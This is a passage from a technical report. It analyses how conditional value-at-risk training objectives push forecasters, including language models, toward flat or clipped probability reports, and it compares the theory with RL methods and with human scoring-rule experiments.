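Under a pooled tail, the best report on a question depends on the other questions in the pool. If every question has the same belief, the pooled report is the single-event report. But suppose half of the questions have belief 0.8 and half have belief 0.99:

| α | Single-event reports | Pooled reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.99 | 0.8 and 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 and 0.983 | 0.8 and 0.95 |
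| 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.98 | 0.79 and 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.967 | 0.65 and 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At α = 0.5, adding the easy questions makes the forecaster report almost honestly on the harder ones, but it then reports the same probability for an event it considers 99% likely and one it considers 80% likely.

Whether this matters depends on who reads the forecasts. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) argues for a separate tail in each situation when shifting risk from one to another is unacceptable, such as in software with guaranteed service quality, where each situation is a different customer. If the questions belong to different readers, the reader of the 99% question loses a good forecast because other readers have harder questions. Mandi and colleagues favour the pooled tail for a decision-maker who faces a stream of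 cases and bears all the losses.

Mandi and colleagues also prove that, for scores, the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs, which makes pooling the more pessimistic measure. If one question always scores 0 and another always scores −1, the separate CVaRs average −0.5 at any α, but the pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is −1. Farsang and colleagues state the reverse inequality for all coherent risk measures, but this example shows that it is false for CVaR.

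Wrongly recorded outcomes can also lead to clipped reports, even without CVaR. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that clipping improves the average log score when the data contain such errors. They cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolves the questions. With evenly spread beliefs and 5% errors, the best clipping range is 0.09 to 0.91, the same as for a pooled tail at α = 0.91. (A forecaster that knew the error rate could score better by reporting 0.05 + 0.9p, the chance that the data will record a "yes", instead of clipping.) So if a model never goes above 91%, its developer can't tell from the reports alone whether CVaR or wrongly recorded outcomes caused the limit.

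### Pooled confidence in answers

The reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness plus a Brier term, has a minimax report of 0 instead of one half. Repeating the threshold argument with this reward gives a range with only an upper limit. The best confidence is the smaller of p and a cap u, where

P(p < u) + E[1 − p; p ≥ u] / (1 − u) = α

If beliefs are evenly spread, the cap is 2α − 1, so at α = 0.8 the model should never state a confidence above 0.6. The cap is zero when α is at most E[1 − p], which is the share of wrong answers if the model's beliefs are accurate.

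Damani and colleagues' trained model answered about 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly. If a model gave the same answers and had accurate beliefs about them, a tail pooled over those questions would make zero the best confidence for every answer at any α up to 0.38. With a single-event tail at α = 0.38, the best confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being right would be 0.87.

### The total over a set of questions

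Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by their total or average score, and a developer might likewise give a model one reward for a whole set of questions. CVaR then applies to the distribution of totals. A bad outcome on one question can be offset by good outcomes on others, so any single event poses less risk to the forecaster.

Take N independent questions, all with the same belief p above one half. Since the questions are alike, the best report r is the same for each. If f is the share of the events that happen, the average score over the set is

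f · S(r, 1) + (1 − f) · S(r, 0)

For r above one half, the score rises linearly with f. The worst totals are therefore those where the fewest events occur, and CVaR is the average score r would earn if each event's probability were the average of f over the lowest fraction α of its distribution. The best report is that average or one half, whichever is larger. With N = 1, this reduces to the single-event result.

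For large N, f is approximately normal, with mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives

r ≈ p − k · √(p(1 − p)/N),  with k = φ(z)/α

where φ is the standard normal density and z its α-quantile. The report never goes below one half. The value of k is 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.40 at α = 0.2 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. For belief 0.8, the reports are as follows, with exact values for one and ten questions and the approximation for the larger sets:

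| Number of questions | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

At α = 0.05, a forecaster that would report 0.5 on a single question reports within one percentage point of its belief when its reward depends on 10,000 questions. The distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many questions. For the Brier score, the distortion adds an average loss of (p − r)² per question, or k²p(1 − p) over the set. For a belief of 0.8 and α = 0.05, the total is about 0.68 with either 100 or 10,000 questions.

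When beliefs differ across questions, the distortion depends on how much each question can move the total. It is then roughly proportional to

[S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] · p(1 − p)

The first factor is the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", which is close to zero for beliefs near one half. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is close to zero for beliefs near 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the distortion is greatest for beliefs of about 0.21 and 0.79. With 10,000 evenly spread beliefs and α = 0.05, a belief of 0.8 is reported about 0.011 too low, while the distortion is 0.003 for a belief of 0.55 and 0.001 for a belief of 0.99.

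The Brier and log scores no longer lead to exactly the same reports here, because the log score's gap between "yes" and "no" grows without limit as the belief approaches certainty. For a belief of 0.99, the log score lowers the report by about 0.002, twice as much as the Brier score.

### Questions with a shared cause

This dilution depends on the questions being independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues point out that the result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many political and economic questions that resolved in 2025, and that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the real world.

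Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether every flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. A forecaster that always reports one half averages a log score of −0.69 per flip in both cases. One that always reports 2/3 averages about −0.64 if the chance of heads is 2/3 and −0.87 if it is 1/3. This gap doesn't shrink with more flips. They use the example to show that a contest with a prize for the top score encourages bold bets on the hidden coin. A tail objective discourages these bets, since at any α up to one half the bold forecaster's CVaR is about −0.87 in a long series.

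In that example, one half is also the honest report. The running example shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster has 10,000 questions about next year's policies and believes that one party has a 75% chance of winning the election. If that party wins, each event has a 90% chance of happening, and if it loses, each has a 50% chance. The belief for every question is again 0.8:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

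With so many questions, the share of events that happen will be very close to either 0.9 or 0.5. At α = 0.05, the party loses in every case in the tail, and the best report is 0.5, compared with 0.79 for 10,000 independent questions. At α = 0.5, half of the tail comes from each election result, so the best report is about 0.7.

The loss of dilution can be expressed as a number of questions. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the share of events that happen varies as much as it would with

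N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent questions, which never exceeds 1/ρ. The election example has a correlation of about 0.19, so no number of such questions has a lower variance than about five independent ones.

Adding more questions about the same year therefore doesn't help much. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a single election can affect only one of them. Their aim is to expose lucky bets, but adding up scores over several periods would also restore some of the dilution under CVaR.

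### The model's own answers to one question

A language model generates its answers at random, so it can give several different probabilities for the same event. A developer can sample a group of answers to one question whose outcome is known, average the worst fraction α of their scores, and then average the results over many questions. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* also defines CVaR over the rewards of a model's own responses, as the 2026 paper does for alignment in general.

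All answers in the group are scored against the same outcome, so if they state the same probability, they get the same score, and CVaR equals that score at every α. The model doesn't know the outcome when it answers, so an honest model with belief p averages G(p) over many such questions. Honesty is optimal at every tail level because the tail average of a group can't exceed the group's mean, and the mean score, averaged over outcomes, can't exceed G(p).

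What this objective penalises is variation in the reports. Suppose that half of the answers state 0.7 and half state 0.9, when the belief is 0.8. Under the ordinary average, the Brier score is −0.17, only 0.01 worse than if every answer said 0.8. At α = 0.5, the tail contains the reports of 0.7 when the event happens and the reports of 0.9 when it doesn't:

0.8 × (−0.09) + 0.2 × (−0.81) = −0.234

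That is 0.074 worse than the −0.16 from honest reporting. In general, reports of p − d and p + d score worse than honest reporting by d² under the ordinary average and by 4p(1 − p)d + d² at α = 0.5, so at α = 0.5 even a small variation lowers the score substantially.

A model that can't remove the variation has a slight incentive to be overconfident. If its reports must lie 0.1 on either side of some centre, then at α = 0.5 the best centre for belief 0.8 is 0.86, which gives a CVaR of −0.230, compared with −0.234 for a centre of 0.8. This pushes reports away from one half, whereas they move toward one half when the tail covers the outcome.

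This protection disappears when the outcome can differ from one answer to the next, as in the task of Damani and colleagues, where some of the model's answers to a question may be right and others wrong. Suppose the model answers a problem 100 times, gets it right 80 times, and always states the same confidence. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the 20 wrong answers. The best confidence is then 0.5 under the Brier score alone and 0 under the reward with correctness, the same as for a single event with belief 0.8. If the model can tell that some of its answers are better than others, the pooled results apply to the group.

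The developer also has to select the tail separately for each question. Ranking answers to different questions together would make the selection depend on outcomes again, because answers to questions with unexpected outcomes would fill the tail.

### What existing methods rank

Published methods for training language models on bad cases differ in what they rank. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes a common procedure that samples a batch of N attempts and updates the model on the worst αN. Every source of variation within the batch then affects which attempts fall in the tail. None of the three methods below used a scoring rule as its reward, so their results show what a tail objective does for other kinds of reward.

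The earliest of them is risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) present in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. RLHF normally maximises the average of a learned reward. Their version samples many prompts, generates a response to each, and updates the model using only the responses with the lowest rewards. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually reduces the share used to α, so that the model first learns what good responses look like.

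They had GPT-2, a small early language model, continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. On the most negative prompts, their method's average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF and −2.61 for the original model. Their method also scored higher than ordinary RLHF on the worst prompts in two tests of non-toxic writing (2.06 against 1.69, and 2.83 against 2.56). Its text was slightly less fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts sample text) of 47.4 instead of 44.3. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the gain on negative film reviews was smaller, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single training run.

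Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 also raised the average reward, from 1.57 to 1.76. Under a scoring rule, an honest forecaster couldn't raise its average this way, because any change to its reports would lower it. The sentiment score depends only on the text, so the model can correct a low score by writing differently.

If the same method used the Brier score, it would rank scores from different questions together, so the pooled result would apply. The best reports would match the forecaster's probabilities in the middle of the range and be clipped at the ends. The pooled tail depends on the mix of prompts, so changing that mix could change the best reports even at a fixed α.

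Liu and colleagues instead take the CVaR over the model's own responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. They describe risk-averse RLHF in the same way, although its algorithm ranks responses to different prompts together. They also give the model the tail level α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. They trained the model on tail levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 and tested it on the levels in between.

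The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. On a task that penalised harmful responses, the single adjustable model had a CVaR of 8.54 at α = 0.2, nearly the same as the 8.58 of a model trained by risk-averse RLHF for that level alone. A model trained at α = 0.9 reached only 5.57. The results for sentiment and toxicity were similar, though sentiment varied a good deal across the five training runs. Another language model, used as a judge, chose the specially trained models' responses in 49% to 56% of comparisons, so the adjustable model performed nearly as well.

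Although this objective ranks only answers to the same prompt, the method can still reward dishonest reports under a scoring rule. Instead of ranking the answers directly, it uses a second network to predict the tail threshold t from the prompt and α. For a forecasting question, the outcome isn't in the network's input, so unless the network has memorised it, it must set the same threshold for "yes" and "no". The threshold formula then gives the CVaR over outcomes and answers together, and the best report is again the single-event one. Computing the threshold from each group's scores, after the outcome is known, would avoid this.

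*RiskPO*, by Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because a single reward carries so little information, it adds up the rewards for a bundle of questions and compares each total with quantiles it tracks during training. Totals in the lowest 20% get extra weight, the next 60% get normal weight, and the top 20% get none. This is equivalent to a weighted sum of the CVaRs at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.

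A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.7% on six difficult mathematics benchmarks. The best competing method averaged 43.9%, and GRPO, a standard method that maximises the average reward, averaged 40.4%. Part of the lead came from two editions of the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, where the gains over the best competitor were equivalent to one and two problems. On two easier sets of mathematics problems, the average lead over that competitor was half a percentage point.

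Bundle size mattered more on those easier problems. Accuracy was 65.8% with single questions, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten. Ren and colleagues explain that quantiles are unstable when bundles are too small, and that too many answers share one learning signal when bundles are large.

Bundling questions would also reduce the distortion of a scoring rule, but a bundle of five would remove only part of it. For independent questions that the forecaster believes each have probability 0.8, using the total score over five questions raises the best report from 0.6 to 0.67 at α = 0.5, and from 0.5 to 0.54 at α = 0.2.

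## How a learner reaches the flat report from samples

In training, the developer draws a batch of scored forecasts, keeps the worst fraction α, and adjusts the model to raise those scores, without using the formulas for the best report. If all the events have the same probability, this should lead to the single-event report, but whether it does depends on how the model produces its reports and on the batch size.

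### Two ways to estimate the gradient

If the model computes its report as a number, the developer can differentiate the score directly. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives Hong and Liu's formula, in which the slope of CVaR is the average slope of the scores in the tail. The formula assumes that the score has zero probability of falling exactly on the edge of the tail. Yes/no events break this assumption, but the formula still holds at any report other than one half, provided the calculation splits the probability of the outcome at the edge.

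A language model writes its report as text, so training can only change how often it gives each report. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived an estimator for this situation and used it to train a Tetris player. It sorts N sampled scores, takes the score v at the edge of the worst αN, and computes

(1/αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − v) · ∇ log π(rᵢ)

The sum runs over the samples with a score Rᵢ of v or lower, and π(rᵢ) is the model's probability of giving the report rᵢ. A report that scores far below v becomes less likely. A report that scores exactly v has no effect, because another sample with the same score would take its place in the tail.

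Suppose the event has probability 0.8, α is 0.1, and the model reports 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise. In a typical batch of 100, five reports of 0.8 turn out wrong and score −0.64. The other five scores in the tail come from reports of 0.5, so v is −0.25. Each wrong report of 0.8 has weight −0.39 and each report of 0.5 has weight zero, so the update makes the model report 0.8 less often.

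Tamar and colleagues warn against applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst samples without subtracting v, because the resulting error can be arbitrarily large and doesn't vanish with more samples. In the example, adding 1 to every score doesn't change the best report. But without the subtraction, it would give the wrong reports of 0.8 a weight of +0.36 and the reports of 0.5 a weight of +0.75, and the net update would make 0.8 more common.

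The estimator is still in use. Chaudhary and colleagues applied it to language models. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* starts from it and adds a gradient for the quantiles inside the tail, which can use every sample. CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so the objective stays the same.

### Many events with probability 0.8

Suppose a learner adjusts its report r directly, with α = 0.1 and the Brier score. In a batch of 100 events, the tail is the ten worst scores, and about 20 events don't happen. When r is above one half, the events that don't happen have the worst scores and fill the tail, except in the about 0.2% of batches with fewer than ten of them. Each scores −r², so the slope is −2r. When r is below one half, the events that happen have the worst scores and fill the tail, and the slope is 2(1 − r).

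At one half the slope jumps from +1 to −1. A learner that starts from the honest report and moves by 0.05 times the slope takes these steps:

| Step | Report | CVaR | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | −0.640 | −0.160 |
| 1 | 0.720 | −0.518 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 0.648 | −0.420 | −0.183 |
| 3 | 0.583 | −0.340 | −0.207 |
| 4 | 0.525 | −0.276 | −0.236 |
| 5 | 0.472 | −0.278 | −0.267 |
| 6 | 0.525 | −0.276 | −0.236 |

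From step 4 onwards the report oscillates around one half, settling into a cycle between 0.474 and 0.526. The slope never becomes small near the best report, so a fixed step always overshoots. The cycle is roughly as wide as the step size, so smaller steps narrow it. The developer can also average the reports, since the two ends of the cycle average exactly one half. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse this kind of training with a fixed step and use the average of all the steps as the result.

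With large batches, the slopes −2r and 2(1 − r) are the same for every event probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A learner that starts with no idea how likely these events are therefore gets no signal to help it tell a 20% event from an 80% one. Under the ordinary average, the slope is 2(p − r), which depends on the event's probability p at every report.

### Blindness to success

About 80 of the 100 honest forecasts in the first batch were correct and scored −0.04. None of these correct forecasts were in the tail, so the learner would have taken the same first step if they had all scored zero.

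Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of their tests, an agent crosses a maze to reach a target. The short path passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages twice the reward for reaching the target. The longer path avoids the guard and has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer that path.

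In most batches, the worst episodes also had the same return, −32, because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target. Every weight Rᵢ − v is then zero, so learning stops. Greenberg and colleagues call a tail of equal returns a tail barrier and prove that escaping it becomes exponentially less likely as the barrier widens beyond α.

An honest language model can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the model from the earlier example reports 0.8 in 60% of its answers instead of 25%. About 12 of every 100 reports are then wrong reports of 0.8, so the worst ten all score −0.64. Since v is also −0.64, the gradient is zero. The model may keep reporting 0.8 most of the time even though 0.5 has a much better CVaR. A learner that adjusts r directly doesn't get stuck, because the slope of −r² isn't zero when the scores are equal.

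If the model's reports vary more, the barrier disappears. With reports spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst tenth of the scores comes from wrong reports above 0.8, and the update makes those reports rarer. The worst tenth then includes lower reports, which the update also makes rarer. The process can continue down to one half only if the model sometimes reports one half.

Many models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. They also prove that the gradient for a confidence value shrinks in proportion as the model states that value less often. They therefore fine-tune the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidences,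 which improved calibration when they then trained on the average reward. The same preparation could help a model trained under CVaR find the flat report.

### Tightening α gradually

To prevent blindness to success, Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1, lower α steadily until it reaches its target 80% of the way through, and then hold it there. Early batches therefore include the successful episodes. With this schedule alone, the agent in the maze learned the short path, which has the best average. It learned the long path only when the researchers also sampled episodes with a costly guard more often and corrected the weights for the extra sampling.

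The schedule helps the search, but the last phase of training has the original objective, so the best report is the same as before. For an event with probability 0.8 and a target of α = 0.1, the best report changes during training as follows:

| Share of training completed | Current α | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 18% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 44% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 53% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

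The model first has an incentive to report honestly and then, for almost half of the training, an incentive to report a probability of 0.5. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that a gradual schedule can leave a model stuck at the policy with the best average return. A forecaster stuck this way would stay honest because the optimiser failed. A developer couldn't rely on that honesty, since a better optimiser would remove it.

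Mead and colleagues propose such an optimiser. Their method keeps every sample but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that a policy with the best CVaR also has the best capped average if the cap is that policy's α-quantile. For the forecaster at α = 0.1, the cap is −0.25. A correct report of 0.8 now counts as −0.25 instead of −0.04, while a wrong one still counts as −0.64. The capped average is −0.328 for reports of 0.8 and −0.25 for reports of 0.5. Reporting 0.8 less often therefore raises the average whatever the current mix of the two reports, so no barrier remains to keep the model at the honest report of 0.8.

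The right cap isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it during training and sets a minimum based on a very cautious policy, such as betting nothing in a gambling game. Mead and colleagues suggest that any task worth training for risk aversion should have a policy that beats this cautious one. No forecasting policy does so inside the flat interval, because always reporting one half is both the cautious policy and the best one.

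### Small batches understate the distortion

The tail of a small batch is a poor sample of the true tail, and the error always favours honesty. Take events with probability 0.96 and α = 0.1. Failures fill 0.04/0.1 = 40% of the true tail, so the best report is 0.6. Now suppose each batch contains ten events and the learner uses only the one with the worst score. For a report above one half, this is a failure unless all ten events happen, which has probability

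0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665

The average slope is therefore 2(0.665 − r), and the report settles at about 0.665 instead of 0.6. A batch with three failures still contributes only one to the tail, so failures make up less of the tail on average than they should. Larger batches reduce the error:

| Batch size | Samples kept | Report settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.626 |
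| 50 | 5 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.600 |

Rounding is also a problem for the batch of five. The learner can't keep half a sample, so it keeps one, which makes the effective tail level 0.2.

The flat interval also shrinks. When the learner trains on the worst of ten samples, the best report is one half for probabilities from 0.067 to 0.933, compared with 0.05 to 0.95 for the exact objective. For an event with probability 0.8, the best report is still one half, because the chance that all ten events happen is only 0.11.

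Levy and colleagues prove that the average tail loss measured in batches never exceeds the true tail loss. The gap is at most of the order of 1/√(αn) for batches of n, and yes/no losses can produce a gap of that order. In their experiments with image classifiers, the gap was negligible even in batches of about ten. It is larger in the example, where honest reports of 0.96 have a true CVaR of −0.37 but the worst score in a batch of ten averages −0.31.

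A developer who tests a tail objective with small batches and then moves to larger ones may therefore see the reports move closer to one half, even though α hasn't changed. Learning the edge of the tail across many batches, as both Liu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues do, largely avoids this dependence on batch size.

### Signs during training

In the six training steps shown earlier, CVaR improved from −0.64 to −0.28 while the average score worsened from −0.16 to −0.24. A developer who plots only the training objective, CVaR, would see steady progress. The clearest warning is that CVaR improves while the average score worsens and the reports cluster at one value. Under the Brier score, that value is one half, and individual scores cluster around −0.25 whether or not the events happen.

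If the tail covers a pool of questions with different probabilities, the reports can pile up at two values instead. With evenly spread beliefs and α = 0.8, a fifth of the reports would be exactly 0.2 and another fifth exactly 0.8.

Calibration error is a poor substitute for the average score because a constant report can bring it to zero. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve alongside calibration error.

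Training on the average reward can also make reports pile up at a few values, so a pile-up doesn't prove a tail effect. Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell, but the model kept using only a few confidence values per question and became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 10% lower. The confidences piled up at a few high values, where they had already been concentrated before training. A tail objective with the same reward would push them towards zero.

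When it is unclear why reports cluster at 0.5, a developer training a model to forecast outside events can add a constant to the score whenever the event happens. This doesn't change the best report under the ordinary average, but under a single-event tail, adding 0.5 to the Brier score should move the cluster from 0.5 to 0.25.

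## Experiments with people and with trained models

Most of the evidence on flat reports comes from people. Volunteers paid by the quadratic rule often report exactly 50% when they know the chance is something else. They aren't maximising CVaR, so these experiments are an analogue of the theory rather than a test of it. There are far fewer experiments on forecasting models trained with CVaR.

### Beliefs inferred from gambles

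To measure shading, an experimenter has to know what a person believes. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, inferred beliefs from choices between gambles. Their 21 subjects first saw series of 20 coin tosses and judged whether each coin was fair or tended to repeat its last result. A report of R percent earned 200R − R² points if the coin was the repeating kind and 10,000 − R² if it was fair. Both payoffs are a rescaled Brier score, equal to 10,000 minus 10,000 times the squared error of the reported probability.

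The subjects then chose among 21 gambles with the same pairs of payoffs, this time knowing the odds. Stating a probability under such a rule amounts to picking one gamble from a list, as *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* also argues, so the researchers could use these choices to correct the earlier reports. If a subject facing a known 80% chance picked the gamble that corresponds to a report of 70%, the researchers treated that subject's earlier reports of 70% as beliefs of 80%. Nine such choices, at chances from 10% to 90%, gave each person a correction curve. The researchers dropped three subjects whose curves fell in places, since such curves can't be inverted.

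The corrections were small. Reports differed from the inferred beliefs by 3.6 percentage points on average, and 79% were within five points. Sonnemans and Offerman found no systematic shading.

However, their method can't detect a flat interval around 50%. When a subject chose the same gamble at several different chances, the researchers took the middle of that range as the belief. The method also made each curve symmetric around 50%, so a report of 50% always became a belief of 50%. Someone who reported 50% for every belief from 30% to 70% would have shown no shading on those questions. The stakes were also low, since each judgment could earn at most 1.25 guilders (about $0.56), and subjects received the total from all their judgments, which dilutes the risk.

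In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman paid 23 subjects by the quadratic rule and 33 a flat fee for estimating how much of a wheel of fortune was blue. The flat-fee group had no financial reason to shade their estimates toward 50%. Over all 20 rounds, the two groups' estimates were about equally good. But in three rounds with relatively extreme probabilities, the quadratic-rule group's estimates would have earned less under that rule than the flat-fee group's, which is what shading would produce. Three people in the quadratic-rule group also fell back on answering 50%. One did so in 16 of the 20 rounds, and the other two did so in all of the last eight or ten.

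### Events with known odds

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) corrected reported probabilities for risk attitudes in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*. Each person judged 100 statements about stock prices and 20 about the roll of two ten-sided dice. The researchers could treat the true odds of the dice as the person's belief, so the dice questions showed what that person reports at each known probability. They used this relationship to correct the same person's judgments about stocks, working back from each report to the belief behind it.

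The 93 subjects reported 50% on 15.3% of the dice questions, about three times the 5% that honest reports would give. After the correction, the probabilities of separate stock price ranges came closer to adding up to the probability of the combined range, but some inconsistency remained. Reading the curve backwards to infer a belief from a report also fails at 50%, because many different beliefs lead to that report.

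A later experiment at the University of Amsterdam measured the pile-up at 50% in more detail. The researchers asked 183 students for the chance that a random whole number would fall in a given range. Each student judged 20 different probabilities, and the computer then picked one judgment for payment. The standard payment was €15 minus €12 times the squared error, so a report of 50% guaranteed €12. For three of the four groups, the researchers shrank the losses below €12 and left the gains above it unchanged:

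| Payment | Students | Average error (points) | Average shading towards 50% (points) | Reports of exactly 50% | Same, when the true chance was 45% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quadratic rule | 45 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Losses shrunk moderately | 42 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| Losses shrunk strongly | 46 | 7.9 | −1.0 | 10.1% | 22.8% |
| Losses shrunk to fit each person | 50 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.0% | 24.0% |

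If everyone had reported honestly, 5% of all reports would have been exactly 50%, and none would have been when the true chance was 45% or 55%. The strong correction, which the researchers based on earlier estimates of loss aversion in the general population, removed the average shading but left an average error of 7.9 points. Basing each person's correction on the coin-flip bet they preferred worked no better.

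The standard rule also led some students to give almost uninformative reports. Under that rule, the rank correlation between reports and true probabilities was 0.5 or lower for one in five students, compared with only one in 46 under the strong correction.

### Why loss aversion also produces a flat interval

A loss-averse person feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose that they compare each payment with what they expected to receive, and that losses count λ times as much as gains. Near one half, reporting 1/2 + ε is almost an even-money bet on the event, so the person accepts it only if p is greater than λ(1 − p). The bet against the event needs the reverse. The person refuses both bets, and reports one half, for any belief from

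1/(1 + λ)  to  λ/(1 + λ)

Above this interval, the best report is p/[p + λ(1 − p)]. Theories that weight outcomes by rank produce a flat interval in a similar way.

A CVaR forecaster has the same flat interval as this person if α = 2/(1 + λ). The reports outside the interval are close too. With λ = 3 and α = 0.5:

| Belief | Report, loss aversion | Report, CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
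| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The Amsterdam data can't distinguish CVaR from loss aversion, because the two models map beliefs to reports so similarly. A flat interval of width 0.4 would roughly match the 39.8% of reports at exactly 50%, and requires α = 0.6 for CVaR or λ = 2.33 for loss aversion. For evenly spread beliefs, CVaR then predicts average shading of 10 points and loss aversion predicts 12. The students' average was 12, but with a standard deviation of 13. Both models predict a report of 50% every time the true chance is 45% or 55%, whereas the students reported 50% only 62% of the time. The group probably included people with very different flat intervals, or none.

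Multiplying all payments by the same number doesn't change the best report in either model. Dividing only the losses by λ makes the loss-averse person report honestly, but it doesn't help a CVaR forecaster with belief 0.6 and α = 0.3. If this forecaster reports anything above one half, its whole tail consists of losses, however small they are. The experiment's success with human subjects therefore doesn't show that the same correction would work under CVaR.

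The students also seem to have judged each question separately. They reported 50% most often when the true chance was close to 50%, as in the single-event theory. Paying for one randomly chosen judgment gives the final payment the same distribution as a pool of all 20 scores. Someone who maximised the CVaR of that payment would either report 50% on every question or be honest near 50% and cautious at the extremes.

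Some shading has nothing to do with risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, which should make risk aversion irrelevant. When they told participants about the incentives, more than 40% of reports about a known probability were false, and the errors tended towards caution. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that reports were biased towards the centre of a distribution that people understood to be uniform. They ruled out hedging and suggest that people's actual beliefs differed from the stated odds. Shrinking losses pushes reports away from 50% whatever caused the shading, so the success of the correction doesn't prove that loss aversion caused it.

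### A model trained on the worst 70% of cases

In a 2024 workshop paper, Verma and colleagues trained a forecasting model on a CVaR objective and measured its calibration. They knew of no earlier work on the question. They use α for the share of cases outside the tail, so their α = 0.3 is α = 0.7 in this report.

Their theory starts from an identity for the loss in the tail:

tail average = overall average + (1 − α) × (tail average − average outside the tail)

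Under an ordinary average, a proper loss splits into a calibration error and a refinement error, the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Verma and colleagues apply this split to all three averages on the right and conclude that improving results for cases in the tail worsens them for the others.

The identity is correct, but the split doesn't hold inside the tail. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, the report is 0.6 and α is 0.2. The tail then consists of the cases where the event doesn't happen, each with a Brier loss of 0.36. The formula gives 0.68 instead, made up of 0.04 for calibration and 0.64 for refinement. It compares reports with the event's overall frequency, although the outcome helps to decide which cases are in the tail. (The paper assumes that losses have a continuous distribution, but tiny variations in the reports would satisfy this and leave the mismatch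 in place.)

Comparing the report with the frequency inside the tail, which is zero in this example, fixes the formula. The whole 0.36 then counts as calibration error. But this changes what good calibration in the tail means, because a forecaster can now improve its calibration there by moving its report further from the true 80%.

Verma and colleagues also state that average calibration and refinement would only improve under CVaR. This can't be true in general, because if a model is flexible enough to give the true probabilities, no other forecasts have a lower average loss.

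In more recent theoretical work, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* studies how well CVaR training generalises from a sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out that the tail's threshold depends on the observed losses, so the objective isn't an average of a fixed loss for each example. For the same reason, the usual link between a low proper loss and good calibration doesn't carry over to CVaR.

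Verma and colleagues simulated 5,000 people, 20% of whom had a rare disease. They trained one logistic regression on the average loss and another on the worst 70% of losses, and tested both on a fifth of the data. They also drew an extra sample of people with the disease.

| Measure | Trained on the average | Trained on the worst 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, everyone | 6.44% | 3.67% |
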